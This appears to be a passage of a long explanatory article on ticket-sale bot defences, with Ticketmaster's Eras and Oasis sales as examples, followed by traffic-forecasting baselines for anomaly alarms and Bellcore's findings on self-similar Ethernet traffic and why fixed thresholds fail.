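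Identifying a broker doesn't always lead to action. The FTC's complaint reproduces an internal Ticketmaster slide from 2018 that attributes 3,188 accounts to Key Investment Group. In February 2024, after learning of the investigation, the firm told Ticketmaster that it had bought 61 tickets to a Bad Bunny concert through 19 accounts, although the ticket limit was six. A support agent replied that this was within the guidelines as long as the accounts and cards were different.

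### How a virtual waiting room works

A virtual waiting room holds visitors on a simple page and lets them into the shop gradually. Some sales let anyone join the waiting room, but Ticketmaster's Verified Fan does most of its screening beforehand, when there is more time. Ticketmaster checks whether each registration seems to come from an individual and whether the account's past behavior suggests a professional reseller. If demand is very high, a lottery decides who receives a code.

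Next, the waiting room puts people in order. Ordering them by arrival time favors bots because they are faster. A random draw among everyone present at the opening removes that advantage but favors anyone who holds many places. In the Eras registration, about 43% of accounts received codes. If the draw was uniform, a broker with 100 accounts that had passed the screening would have expected about 43 codes, while a fan with one account would have had about a 43% chance of receiving one.

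The waiting room then releases people at a rate the checkout can handle. Ticketmaster says a stadium show usually takes about an hour to sell out. With 45,000 seats and three tickets per buyer, that is 15,000 buyers an hour, or about four a second. If the shop slows down, the seller can release people more slowly, as Ticketmaster did in the Eras presale, but everyone still in line then waits longer.

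A waiting room protects only the systems behind it. The login page and the queue have to withstand the full surge, and a bot that can send requests directly to another server avoids the queue. Releasing people too quickly moves the crowd to the next page. When tickets for the rock band Oasis's reunion tour went on sale in August 2024, some fans reached the front of the queue and then spent more than 90 minutes on a "confirming availability" screen (The Stack, *Oasis fans hit by Ticketmaster confirming availability wheel of death*, 2024).

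The last step is to check the buyers. According to the FTC, Ticketmaster compares names, billing addresses, accounts, card numbers, internet addresses and cookies to enforce its limits, and sometimes texts buyers a code. Key Investment Group allegedly got around these checks with false names, thousands of card numbers, services that hide internet addresses, and devices that hold dozens of phone SIM cards and collect the codes automatically.

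Checks can continue after the sale. If the artist or venue agrees, Ticketmaster delays delivering the tickets while it looks for bulk purchases. It can then cancel suspicious orders and sell the tickets again at face value. Once a broker has resold a ticket, canceling it would probably punish a fan who has paid a higher price.

### Oasis fans taken for bots

Oasis tickets went on sale in Britain and Ireland on August 31, 2024. Pollstar's *Ticketmaster Makes Voluntary Changes Following Oasis Tickets Investigation In UK* calls it the biggest sale in Ticketmaster's history. Some people had trouble reaching the site before the sale began. One fan, quoted in NME's *Fans in queue for Oasis tickets complain about website* (2024), started in 280,000th place and was 148th after eight hours, when the site kicked them out. The line had moved by about ten places a second, partly because some people gave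 up.

Others lost their places because Ticketmaster's software flagged them as bots. After more than seven hours in the queue, some saw a message saying that "something about your browsing behaviour or network connection" had raised suspicion and suggesting they try another device or location. One was using Ticketmaster's own app and had logged in to an old account. Another had reached the point of purchase, according to The Herald's *Ticketmaster blocks Oasis fans suspecting bots*.

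Ticketmaster advised fans to use only one tab, clear their cookies and turn off any VPN, a service that routes a person's traffic through another network and can hide their location. A security specialist quoted in City AM's *IT experts say ‘huge possibility’ of Oasis tickets being bought by bots* (2024) said that bots use VPNs to hide their location, and that detection software often mistakes real users for bots. Many ordinary people use VPNs too, and anxious fans may well open several tabs, so bot-like behavior becomes more common among real people during a sale like this one.

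False alarms probably occurred, but we can't tell from the complaints how often. Ticketmaster said millions of fans were using the site. If its software had judged 99.9% of two million fans correctly and wrongly suspended the rest, 2,000 people would have had reason to complain. The UK's competition regulator investigated the sale, but its inquiry concerned prices and the information given to buyers.

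More accusations came five months later, on February 7, 2025, when some ticket holders received emails saying that Ticketmaster had identified their purchases as made by bots and canceled them. Music Business Worldwide's *Ticketmaster cancels some Oasis reunion tour tickets* describes a fan from Cumbria who had bought four tickets at £150 each after trying all day. A Spanish fan had spent more than £3,000 on tickets, flights and accommodation for a family trip. The emails asked people to fill out a form to resolve the problem, according to The Independent's *Look back in anger*.

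A later check can use more evidence, such as links between accounts that nobody could have examined during the sale, but its mistakes do more harm. Someone wrongly suspended in the queue loses a day and perhaps the chance of a ticket, whereas someone whose ticket is wrongly canceled in February may also have paid for a flight. Letting buyers appeal before the cancellation takes effect would reduce that harm.

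### Identity checks and AI agents

At the 2023 hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked why a bank could tell customers from bots when Ticketmaster couldn't. One reason is that a bank usually checks a customer's identity before opening an account, while for years a Ticketmaster account required little more than an email address and a phone number. In a separate lawsuit against Live Nation and Ticketmaster, the FTC alleges that the company decided against outside identity verification in 2021 because it was "too effective" and would have reduced income from brokers. By January 2026 the company had changed its approach. Live Nation executive Dan Wall told senators that identity verification was its most recent defense, according to Medill on the Hill's *Senators unite on need to solve unfair ticketing practices by automated bots* (2026).

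Identity checks matter more now that AI agents can use websites on people's behalf. A fan could ask an agent to wait in the queue and buy two seats. The agent is a bot, but it represents one person who wants to attend the concert, which a puzzle that tests for humans can't detect.

The US Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016 prohibits people from circumventing the technical controls that enforce ticket limits or the order of purchase, and from knowingly selling tickets obtained that way. It doesn't prohibit automation itself. An agent that logs in to its owner's account, waits in the queue and stays within the ticket limit therefore seems legal. An agent that disguises itself to get past a bot filter might not be, even if it buys only one ticket.

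A seller's defenses can be stricter than the law. In 2023, Live Nation described Verified Fan as sorting registrations into individuals and bots, which leaves no obvious place for a bot that acts for an individual. The software that suspended Oasis fans judged browsing behavior and network connections, and an agent running in a data center could easily look suspicious on both. If a seller tied each place in the queue to one verified person, it would matter much less whether that person or an agent clicked the buttons.

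Verification has drawbacks too, because every buyer must provide proof of identity and a broker can still pay real people to buy tickets. Live Nation argues that making resale less profitable would be more effective, for example by letting artists limit resale to face value. Rival resale companies object that such restrictions protect Ticketmaster's own business. Few artists impose them, according to Live Nation, so for most shows a broker who gets past the checks can still sell at a profit.

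## Forecasting normal traffic: seasons, holidays and announced events

Ticketmaster chose the date of the Eras presale, but a monitor trained only on the site's past traffic would still have raised an alarm when the sale opened, because its baseline would have been for an ordinary Tuesday in November. Engineers have long tried to build baselines that follow daily and weekly cycles, allow for holidays and adapt to growth. But the more a baseline can adapt, the more likely the monitor is to miss a harmful surge.

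### Brutlag's system at WebTV

*Aberrant Behavior Detection in Time Series for Network Monitoring* (Brutlag, 2000) describes how forecasting was added to RRDtool, an open-source program that stores and graphs measurements. Brutlag worked at WebTV, which provided internet access through televisions to more than a million subscribers. Its staff couldn't watch charts for hundreds of computers and thousands of running programs, and fixed limits, such as an alert at 80% memory use, missed subtler changes. Brutlag wanted a method that was simple enough for technicians to understand and allowed for daily cycles, gradual growth and fluctuations that are larger at some hours than others.

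The system uses Holt-Winters forecasting, an older method that divides traffic into a level (*a*), a trend (*b*) and a seasonal term (*c*) for each point in the cycle. Let *y*ₜ be the traffic at time *t* and *m* the number of measurements in a cycle, which is 288 for a daily cycle measured every five minutes. The forecast for the next measurement is

*ŷ*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *b*ₜ + *c*ₜ₊₁₋ₘ.

After each measurement, the program updates all three parts:

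- Level: *a*ₜ = α(*y*ₜ − *c*ₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(*a*ₜ₋₁ + *b*ₜ₋₁)
- Trend: *b*ₜ = β(*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ₋₁) + (1 − β)*b*ₜ₋₁
- Season: *c*ₜ = γ(*y*ₜ − *a*ₜ) + (1 − γ)*c*ₜ₋ₘ

Each new value is a weighted average of the old estimate and an estimate based on the latest measurement. The weights α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1, and larger ones make the forecast adapt faster. For the last 45 minutes to carry 95% of the weight in the level, α has to be about 0.28. The trend should change much more slowly. Brutlag's example is a β of 0.0024, which gives the last day's measurements less than half the weight.

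The program also tracks how far traffic usually strays from the forecast at each point in the cycle:

*d*ₜ = γ|*y*ₜ − *ŷ*ₜ| + (1 − γ)*d*ₜ₋ₘ.

The normal band runs from *ŷ*ₜ − δ*d*ₜ₋ₘ to *ŷ*ₜ + δ*d*ₜ₋ₘ, and Brutlag recommended a δ between 2 and 3. The band can therefore be wide during a busy evening and narrow at 1 a.m. Bursty traffic needs a wider band.

A measurement outside the band is a violation. Raising an alarm for every violation would cause too many false alarms, so the system raises one only after several violations within a moving window. Brutlag set the defaults at a threshold of seven violations and a window of nine measurements, or 45 minutes, so an alarm comes at least half an hour after the first violation. The 87-second flood against the European betting site would have ended long before that. An operator can shorten the minimum delay to about ten minutes by choosing a threshold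 of three and a window of five, but this makes false alarms more likely.

WebTV's own traffic produced a questionable alarm. On May 31, 2000, traffic on a link between two data centers fell to zero in the early morning, jumped, and rose again in the early afternoon. It left the band twice, for about two hours each time. Scheduled downtime had caused the fall and the first jump, and Brutlag thought it might explain the rest of the day too. The equations have no term for planned events. Brutlag saw the system as a way to draw a technician's attention to unusual traffic, leaving the technician to decide whether it mattered.

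### An announced event in numbers

Suppose a site measures its traffic every five minutes and forecasts it with a weekly cycle. The level is 1,000 requests a second, the trend is zero and the seasonal term for Tuesday evening is 500, so the forecast is 1,500. If the usual deviation is 100 and δ is 2, the band runs from 1,300 to 1,700.

One Tuesday, an event that the site has advertised for weeks brings traffic to 2,600. Every measurement is a violation, and the system raises a false alarm after about half an hour. The operator could have prevented this by adding an expected event effect of 1,000 to the forecast. The forecast would have been 2,500 and the band 2,300 to 2,700, which includes the observed 2,600.

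The same correction can hide a harmful process. If the event accounts for only 1,000 of the extra requests a second, the other 100 might come from a runaway process, and nothing on the chart would suggest it. A process that small would also stay inside the band on an ordinary Tuesday, but without the correction, the event would have set off a false alarm that might have led somebody to examine the traffic and find the process.

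Overestimating an event's traffic hides more abnormal activity. If the event brings only 700 extra requests, a runaway process can add another 500 before traffic reaches 2,700, the top of the band. On an ordinary Tuesday, the same process would push traffic to 2,000 and trigger an alarm.

Operators often know an event's date much better than its size. Niantic knew when it would launch Pokémon GO but greatly underestimated demand, whereas the Australian Bureau of Statistics forecast early-evening demand on census night well. Operators who are unsure of the size can widen the band of traffic they treat as normal during the event, but a wider band also hides larger problems.

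### What the forecast learns from an event

An event can also distort the baseline after it ends. If the program treats the 2,600 as normal traffic, with γ at 0.1 and the level held fixed, next week's seasonal term is

0.1 × (2,600 − 1,000) + 0.9 × 500 = 610.

The same weight updates the deviation, which doubles:

0.1 × |2,600 − 1,500| + 0.9 × 100 = 200.

The result depends on what the operator does about the event before the update:

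| Treatment of the event | Next week's forecast | Deviation | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip the update | 1,500 | 100 | 1,300 to 1,700 |
| Subtract the expected 1,000 first | 1,510 | 100 | 1,310 to 1,710 |
| Learn the event as normal | 1,610 | 200 | 1,210 to 2,010 |

If a runaway process adds 500 requests a second the following Tuesday, traffic reaches 2,000. Either of the first two treatments triggers an alarm, but the contaminated baseline doesn't, mainly because its band is wider. Its forecast has risen by only 110. The seasonal error shrinks by a tenth each week, so it takes between six and seven weeks to halve.

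In practice the level moves too, and much faster. With α at 0.1, each new measurement closes a tenth of the remaining gap between the forecast and the event's traffic. After 17 violations, or 85 minutes, the band has risen enough to include the event's traffic, and the alarm stops even though traffic is still 1,100 above normal. WebTV's example also used an α of 0.1, which may be why each of its alarms lasted only about two hours. Once a long event ends, the level is too high, and ordinary traffic can fall below the band and set off another alarm.

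A gradual rise may not trigger an alarm. If traffic climbs by 20 requests a second every five minutes, the forecast lags behind by at most 200 (20/0.1), and the measurements never leave the band. Traffic can gain 1,000 requests a second this way in a little over four hours.

A smaller α would reduce both problems, but the system would then keep raising alarms long after the start of a lasting increase, such as the growth that AI crawlers have caused on some sites. The operator has to choose how soon higher traffic should count as normal, because measurements from the first hour of a permanent rise look just like those from a temporary one.

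### Robust decomposition and holiday terms

Later methods tried to keep unusual traffic out of the baseline. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) describes one that Hochenbaum and colleagues at Twitter developed for the company's metrics. Their program separates a series into a trend, a repeating season and a remainder, then searches the remainder for outliers. The test finds the value farthest from the center relative to the spread, removes it, recalculates the center and spread, and repeats. It reports the values that are too extreme to attribute to chance.

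Removing the seasonal pattern first lets the test find what the researchers called local anomalies, which are values within the day's normal range that occur at the wrong time. For example, 1,500 requests a second may be ordinary in the evening but alarming at 4 a.m., when the site usually receives 400.

Twitter's method also uses medians. According to *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Advanced Manufacturing* (2019), it divides the data into blocks and takes each block's median as the trend, because a few extreme values barely affect a median. For example, the mean of 1,480, 1,500, 1,510, 1,520 and 2,600 is 1,722, but the median is 1,510. An event that fills more than half of a block will still shift the median. Past epidemics can similarly distort health agencies' baselines for seasonal illness.

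Preventing a false alarm during the event itself requires information about the event. A robust baseline doesn't prevent the alarm and may even make it more likely, because 2,600 stands out more against a forecast that hasn't moved.

Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook, lets users supply that information as a list of dates. Taylor and Letham (2018), in *Forecasting at Scale*, described it as a regression model whose parts people can interpret and adjust. In its basic form,

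*y*(*t*) = *g*(*t*) + *s*(*t*) + *h*(*t*) + ε,

where *g* is growth, *s* is the seasons, *h* is the effect of holidays and ε is whatever remains. The holiday term is zero on ordinary days. On each listed date, it adds an amount that Prophet estimates from earlier occurrences of the same holiday. If a festival added 900, 1,000 and 1,100 requests a second in the last three years, the model will expect about 1,000 this year.

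Taylor and Letham considered false alarms as well as planning. Their slides, *Prophet Forecasting at Scale*, give the example of a spike in bug reports that could come from a real fault or a holiday in Brazil. A user can also list events that aren't holidays, as O'Reilly's *Forecasting Holiday Effects* does with a food festival.

The extra term helps keep a past event's surge out of the seasonal pattern, much like subtracting 1,000 in the example above. If an event has never happened before, Prophet has no data for estimating its effect, so the operator must supply an estimate, perhaps from registrations, advance sales or a similar event.

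### Moving holidays, surprises and short histories

A yearly seasonal pattern works for Christmas but not for Easter, which fell on April 20 in 2025 and April 5 in 2026. A forecast that copied the previous year's calendar would have been wrong twice in 2026, on Easter and on April 20, an ordinary Monday. Listing the holiday's date for each year avoids both errors. Users of LinkedIn's forecasting library should enter each year's dates, and keep two events in separate tables if they might fall on the same day, according to its documentation, *Holidays and Events*.

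Even when a forecast has the right dates, a holiday's effect is hard to estimate because there are few past examples. Three years of traffic contain about 156 Tuesdays but only three Easters. If the site's audience doubled over those years, or one Easter coincided with a major news story, the average of the three may predict the next one poorly.

An event calendar also contains only what people put in it. The FCC's technical staff didn't know about John Oliver's segment, so even an excellent event model would have had no entry for that Sunday. Nobody could have entered the surge in searches for Michael Jackson in advance. In such cases, an operator can use a forecast to measure how far traffic is above normal, but must look elsewhere for the cause.

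New services have little past traffic to learn from. Brutlag's program uses the first cycle to set the seasonal terms and the second to set the deviations, so a weekly cycle takes two weeks to initialize. The starting values then fade slowly. With a daily cycle and a γ of 0.1, the initial value still makes up 39% of a seasonal term after ten days. If a site's launch draws a crowd on the first day, the baseline will be too high for some time.

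Twitter's method needs a longer history because the decomposition it relies on requires at least seven cycles to capture the seasonal pattern accurately, according to *Anomaly Detection on Seasonal Metrics via Robust Time Series Decomposition* (2020). A daily pattern therefore takes a week of data, and a weekly one takes seven weeks. By the same rule, a yearly pattern would take seven years, and few websites stay the same for that long.

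### Tests of pretrained models

A pretrained forecasting model might remove the wait, because it is a neural network that has learned from a very large collection of time series and can forecast a new one from its recent measurements alone. Tests in 2025 and 2026 on data from computer systems and networks have given mixed results on whether such models beat simple methods.

Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, tested six pretrained models on requests to Huawei's cloud in four data centers. The simplest baseline, a seasonal copy that repeats the previous day's traffic, beat all six models in every data center and at every forecast length. Cohen, Khwaja and colleagues (2025), in *This Time is Different*, found nearly the opposite in 2,807 sets of metrics from the monitoring company Datadog. Their own model, Toto, had 38%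 less error than a seasonal copy.

In *CENTILE*, Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested their model on hourly traffic from the Czech academic network. The model, trained on earlier traffic from the same network, was only slightly more accurate than assuming the next hour would equal the last.

All three tests use the mean absolute scaled error, which is a forecast's average error divided by that of a simple forecast. Lower scores are better. The simple forecast or the way its error was calculated differs between tests, so scores are comparable only within a row.

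| Test | Pretrained model | Simple methods |
|---|---|---|
| Toner and colleagues: one data center, 8 hours ahead | 1.711 (VisionTS, the best of six) | 1.398 (seasonal copy) |
| Cohen and colleagues: Datadog's metrics | 0.617 (Toto) | 1 (seasonal copy), 0.842 (exponential smoothing) |
| Zhang and colleagues: 1 hour ahead | 0.928 (CENTILE) | 1 (last value) |
| Zhang and colleagues: 24 hours ahead | 1.034 (CENTILE) | 1 (last value) |

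The choice of data probably explains much of the disagreement. Toner and colleagues selected busy series and left out highly random ones, which favors copying the previous day. They also gave the models just over 43 hours of past traffic, less than two daily cycles. VisionTS did best mainly because its forecasts were similar to a copy of the previous day, with a median correlation of 0.9992 between the two in one data center. In one typical failure, three other models missed an obvious daily pattern, and a fourth reproduced the pattern but not the spikes.

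Datadog's metrics are less regular, so copying past values works badly. Toto had also trained on metrics from Datadog's production systems, while the test data came from the company's separate staging systems. The test data was therefore new to Toto but very similar to its training data. That advantage can't fully explain Toto's result, because three models from other developers, which scored between 0.710 and 0.726, also beat automatic exponential smoothing, the family of methods that includes Holt-Winters.

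Pretrained models have improved since then. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) introduces five new versions of Toto. On the Datadog test, the largest had an average rank of 3.88, compared with 6.94 for the original. The paper acknowledges that a well-fitted seasonal model still extends a simple repeating signal more cleanly. Even the largest new version lost some of the pattern when forecasting 8,192 steps of an artificial signal, equivalent to about four weeks of five-minute measurements.

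Average error may be the wrong test for an alarm, because a monitor needs an accurate upper limit, and a model with unremarkable average forecasts can still set a better one. Zhang and colleagues tested upper limits by using each method to set a network's capacity for the next hour. With a weighted average of past traffic, the method operators commonly use, demand exceeded capacity 20.5% of the time. With CENTILE and similar spare capacity, demand exceeded capacity 9.0% of the time.

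Those limits would be too low to raise an alarm at every violation. When CENTILE aimed for a limit above 95% of measurements, traffic exceeded it 4.7% of the time. For one link measured every hour, that is about eight violations a week with nothing wrong. The highest percentile Toto 2.0 predicts is the 90th, which about one in ten measurements of ordinary traffic should exceed. An operator would need to extrapolate a higher limit or, like Brutlag, require several violations before raising an alarm.

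Researchers have done little testing of calendar information. In *Time-Series Foundation Models for ISP Traffic Forecasting*, Liu, Farkiani and Crowley (2025) applied a small IBM model to 40 weeks of the same Czech traffic and found that adding weekend and holiday markers made almost no difference. They concluded that the model already captured the regular patterns. This is plausible for weekends, but the evidence for holidays is weak because no annual holiday occurs twice in 40 weeks, and a few holiday hours barely affect an error averaged over months.

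The IBM model matched or beat neural networks trained on this network's traffic, but Liu and colleagues didn't compare it with a seasonal copy. Its hourly forecasts for whole institutions explained about a quarter of the variation in traffic, and its ten-minute forecasts less than a tenth. The model therefore missed much of the variation on this network, and a threshold would have to allow for it. Toto doesn't use calendar dates, so its forecasts can't account for a ticket sale that opens tomorrow.

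### When a model forecasts the anomaly too

An alarm based on forecast error can also miss abnormal traffic if the model predicts that traffic accurately. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normality Constraint Learning* that pretrained models have learned such a wide range of patterns that they may predict abnormal data as accurately as normal data. After an hour of traffic at 2,600 requests a second, such a model may correctly predict that the rate will continue. Holt-Winters has the same weakness because its level moves with recent traffic.

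*Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports a similar pattern in industrial data. The forecast error reliably peaked at the start and end of an anomaly, which suggests that these models detect changes better than they label the whole abnormal period. An operator who dismisses the first alarm may not get another until the surge ends.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy leaves the pretrained model unchanged and adds a small component that learns from a few stretches of normal data. The component finds the main patterns in the model's internal representations of those stretches, then pulls later representations toward those patterns. The forecast stays closer to normal, so abnormal traffic produces a larger forecast error. The method improved detection for several kinds of pretrained model. Somebody must still supply clean examples of normal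 traffic, and if those examples include no planned events, the component may make the next planned event look more abnormal too.

A monitor could instead compare traffic with a forecast made the day before, which a new surge can't have influenced. But forecasting that far ahead is less accurate, and CENTILE did worse than the last-value forecast 24 hours ahead.

### Baselines in commercial protection services

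Services that block attacks learn baselines too, and some use simpler rules than these forecasts. Fortinet's *Managing baseline traffic statistics*, written for an older version of its protection device, gives an example based on the packet rate of the busiest single source. The device learned a baseline of 9,774 packets a second and multiplied it by a default of 300% to get a minimum threshold of 29,322. The threshold could then rise to at most 150% of that minimum, or 43,983. This cap limits how far a slowly growing attack can raise the threshold.

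Before a planned surge, an operator could raise the percentage. At 600%, the minimum threshold in this example would be 58,644. That would help if many customers arrived through one shared address, but it would also let a single attacker send twice as much traffic before crossing the threshold.

Cloudflare's *Adaptive DDoS Protection* describes profiles built from the highest traffic rates on each of the past seven days. The service recalculates them daily and keeps a separate profile for each characteristic it tracks, such as the sender's country or the browser's user agent. It discards the highest 5% of rates to exclude outliers. If the rates are measured at even intervals over a day, 5% of them covers 72 minutes, so a short surge would not affect the profile, but an event lasting all evening would raise it.

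A seven-day window covers every day of the week, but it includes an annual holiday only if one fell in the past week. It also has no data on a presale or a census night until the event begins. But an event drops out of the window after a week, whereas a Holt-Winters seasonal component can retain traces of it for months. Separate profiles by country can catch a foreign attack too small to noticeably change total traffic. They could also flag legitimate visitors from a country that usually sends little traffic, such as emigrants following an election in their home country.

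Cloudflare says only that traffic deviating from a profile "may be malicious". According to Cloudflare's *How DDoS protection works*, its systems also examine request headers, requested paths and the error codes that customers' servers return.

According to Google Cloud's *Adaptive Protection overview*, when the tool detects a possible attack, it suggests a filtering rule and estimates what percentage of baseline traffic the rule would catch. The operator sees this estimate before agreeing to the rule. It includes one figure for the service under attack and another for all the services that share its security policy. A rule that would catch 30% of baseline traffic would shut out many regular users.

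During an event, a rule that would block only a low percentage of baseline traffic may still block many legitimate visitors, because the baseline describes earlier visitors. Suppose a site publishes a new page for a ticket sale and the service misclassifies the surge as an attack. A rule that blocks requests for that page would block 0% of baseline traffic, since nobody had requested the page before, but it would block everyone who came for tickets.

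## Bellcore's Ethernet measurements and the failure of fixed thresholds

Even with a perfect forecast of average traffic, a monitoring system needs a threshold for how far above the average a count must rise to trigger an alarm. A common threshold is three standard deviations. It causes few false alarms if counts follow a bell curve and each minute's count is unrelated to the next, but measurements since 1989 show that network traffic often meets neither condition.

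### What Bellcore recorded

Until the early 1990s, engineers mostly described data traffic with models borrowed from telephone networks. In the standard one, the Poisson model, packets arrive independently at a steady average rate. Bursts in such traffic are short and average out over longer periods or when many senders share a link. Engineers therefore expected busy networks to have smoother traffic than quiet ones.

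Bellcore, a telephone research company in New Jersey, had unusually good data for testing this. Bellcore researcher Daniel Wilson had built a monitor that recorded the size and arrival time of every packet on an office network using Ethernet, the usual technology for connecting computers within a building. The arrival times were accurate to within 100 microseconds at first, and later to within 20. Leland, Taqqu and colleagues (1994) analyzed four of these recordings, each with about 28 million packets, in *On the Self-similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic (Extended Version)*.

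| Recording | Network | Hours | Active machines | Capacity used in the busy hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1989 | One laboratory | 27 | about 120 | 15.1% |
| October 1989 | The same laboratory, with faster computers | 21 | about 140 | 30.7% |
| January 1990 | A second laboratory and the company's internet link | 40 | about 1,200 | 15.8% |
| February 1992 | The building's main cable | 48 | about 600 | 5.0% |

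The Bellcore researchers charted the August 1989 traffic at five time scales, from packets per 100 seconds down to packets per hundredth of a second, each scale ten times finer than the last. Apart from a hint of a daily cycle in the coarsest chart, all five looked alike. By contrast, artificial Poisson traffic with a similar packet size and arrival rate looked like featureless noise when each count covered more than a few hundred milliseconds.

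An earlier conference version, *On the Self-Similar Nature of Ethernet Traffic* (1993), states that a burst has "no natural length". A burst lasting several minutes consists of shorter bursts separated by quieter gaps, and each shorter burst consists of even shorter ones. An operator therefore can't pick an averaging period long enough to remove the bursts, or treat a surge as abnormal just because of how long it has lasted.

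The height of a burst also depends on the interval over which traffic is counted. In a two-week recording from October 1989, traffic to and from other networks peaked at about 150 times its average when the researchers counted it in five-second intervals, and at about 710 times its average in five-millisecond intervals. An alarm set at 200 times the average would have gone off with the shorter intervals but not with the longer ones.

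### Self-similarity and the Hurst parameter

Traffic is self-similar if it looks about equally bursty at every time scale. The exact definition uses correlation, the degree to which a high count at one time goes with a high count some time later. A series of counts is exactly self-similar if averaging it over blocks of *m* intervals leaves its pattern of correlations unchanged for every *m*, and asymptotically self-similar if the patterns agree only for large *m*.

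The Hurst parameter, *H*, measures how slowly fluctuations average out. If single counts have a standard deviation of σ, averages over *m* counts have a standard deviation of

σ × *m*^(*H* − 1).

When counts are unrelated to one another, *H* is 0.5 and the formula becomes σ/√*m*. Averaging over 100 intervals cuts the standard deviation to a tenth. At an *H* of 0.85, the same averaging only halves it, and as *H* approaches 1, averaging barely reduces it.

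Correlations between distant counts cause the difference. In the usual models, these correlations decay exponentially, so counts far enough apart are practically unrelated. In self-similar traffic with *H* above 0.5, the correlation between counts *k* intervals apart falls only as *k*^(2*H* − 2). At an *H* of 0.85, the correlation at 100 intervals is still a quarter of that at one interval. Statisticians call this slow decay long-range dependence.

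For an ordinary hour in August 1989, three methods of estimating *H* gave 0.79, 0.80 and 0.82. A more rigorous method gave values between about 0.85 and 0.95 for packet counts from ordinary hours in all four recordings. During the quietest hours in 1990 and 1992, *H* fell to about 0.70, and to about 0.55 for traffic to and from other networks, which is close to the Poisson value. Leland and colleagues attributed the drop to machines' automatic messages, which made up most of the traffic at those hours and arrived more evenly than the traffic people generated during the day.

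An alarm set using the wrong *H* can fail badly. Suppose a site's one-minute counts average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, and the operator also watches 100-minute averages to catch slower problems. If each minute's count were unrelated to the others, those averages would have a standard deviation of 20, and the operator would set the threshold three standard deviations above the mean, at 1,060. With an *H* of 0.85, the standard deviation is about 100, so 1,060 is only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If the averages follow a bell curve, about 27% of ordinary ones would exceed the threshold, instead of the intended 0.135%.

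The baseline is also less certain. A day contains 1,440 one-minute counts, but when *H* is 0.85, their average is only as reliable as the average of about nine independent counts (1,440^0.3 ≈ 9).

### How ordinary senders produce long bursts

These fluctuations can occur without a flash crowd, an attack or a runaway process. Leland and colleagues suggested that they come from many computers that each alternate between busy periods, when they send at a steady rate, and silent periods. The essential assumption is that the lengths of these periods have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but far more common than a bell curve predicts. The share of periods longer than *u* falls roughly as *u*^(−α), with α between 1 and 2.

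At an α of 1.2, one in 16 of the busy periods that last more than a second also last more than 10 seconds. One in 250 lasts more than 100 seconds, and one in 4,000 more than 1,000 seconds. At any moment, some computers are therefore in the middle of very long busy periods, and total traffic stays high until enough of those end. With many such senders, the combined traffic has

*H* = (3 − α) / 2.

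An α of 1.2 gives an *H* of 0.9. As α rises toward 2, long periods become rarer and *H* falls toward 0.5.

Leland and colleagues hadn't yet checked how long individual users' busy periods were. Park and Willinger, in *Self-Similar Network Traffic*, review later work that found heavy tails in those periods and in the sizes of files on Unix computers and on the web. Most files are small, but a few enormous ones account for much of the traffic and take a long time to send. Researchers can test this explanation by measuring files, whereas a sufficiently flexible statistical model can fit almost any traffic chart.

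The best numerical test comes from Fontugne, Abry and colleagues (2017), who studied a link carrying traffic for Japanese universities and research institutes in *Scaling in Internet Traffic*. In a three-day recording from 2013, the number of packets per flow had an α of 1.19. For that α, the formula predicts an *H* of 0.905, and they measured 0.90 ± 0.05.

Heavy tails also mean that the longer a transfer has been running, the longer it will probably continue, even if nothing is wrong. At an α of 1.2, a transfer that has lasted a minute has an even chance of lasting another 47 seconds, and one that has lasted an hour has an even chance of lasting another 47 minutes.

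### Three standard deviations above a skewed average

Long-range dependence concerns the order of the counts. A threshold's false alarm rate also depends on their distribution, meaning how often each size occurs. If one-minute counts follow a bell curve, 0.135% of them exceed a threshold set three standard deviations above the average, which produces about two false alarms a day (1,440 × 0.00135).

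Traffic counts can't fall below zero but can rise very high, so their distribution is often skewed. A common model is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, called the log-scale deviation, measures the skew.

A site might have a median of 1,000 requests a minute and a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale. A few very busy minutes pull the average up to 1,649 and the standard deviation to 2,161, so an alarm threshold three standard deviations above the average is 8,132. On the log scale, that threshold is only 2.1 standard deviations above the median, and 1.8% of ordinary minutes exceed it, causing about 26 false alarms a day.

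The same calculation for milder skew, with thresholds given as multiples of the average, shows that the problem begins early:

| Log-scale deviation | Threshold at three standard deviations | False alarms a day | Threshold that would give two a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 5 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | 14 | 2.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 22 | 3.96 |
| 1 | 4.93 | 26 | 12.2 |

The number of false alarms levels off because the rare large counts also inflate the standard deviation, which raises the threshold. The last column shows how fixing the problem with a higher threshold would let harmful surges go undetected. On the most skewed site, a harmful surge to ten times the average would raise no alarm, so volume is a poor signal there.

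Alasmar, Clegg and colleagues (2020), in *Internet Traffic Volumes Are Not Gaussian*, give good evidence that real traffic has this shape. They examined 232 traffic recordings from universities, homes, businesses and backbone links, made over 18 years. When they measured volume every tenth of a second, the log-normal fitted 211 of the recordings better than three alternative distributions did, and a separate test favored it over the bell curve. It also fitted well at intervals from five milliseconds to five seconds. Most of the exceptions came from links that were full or out of service much of the time.

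They also used both distributions to choose a capacity that traffic on one link should exceed only 1% of the time. A bell-curve formula gave 344.8 megabits per second, which traffic exceeded 4.2% of the time. The log-normal distribution gave 444.3, which traffic exceeded 1.2% of the time.

The longest interval in these tests was five seconds, so the one-minute example above is an extrapolation. A site whose counts were closer to a bell curve would have fewer false alarms, but even a log-scale deviation of 0.1 produces more than twice as many as a true bell curve would.

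### Why false alarms come in clusters

Long-range dependence keeps traffic above or below its average for long stretches, so an average of 26 false alarms a day can come from several days with none followed by one with more than a hundred. If traffic levels in different minutes were unrelated, the daily total would usually stay between about 16 and 36.

An operator can dismiss a single minute over the threshold as chance, but 30 clustered in one hour look like an event. If the operator finds no cause, they may start to suspect an attack.

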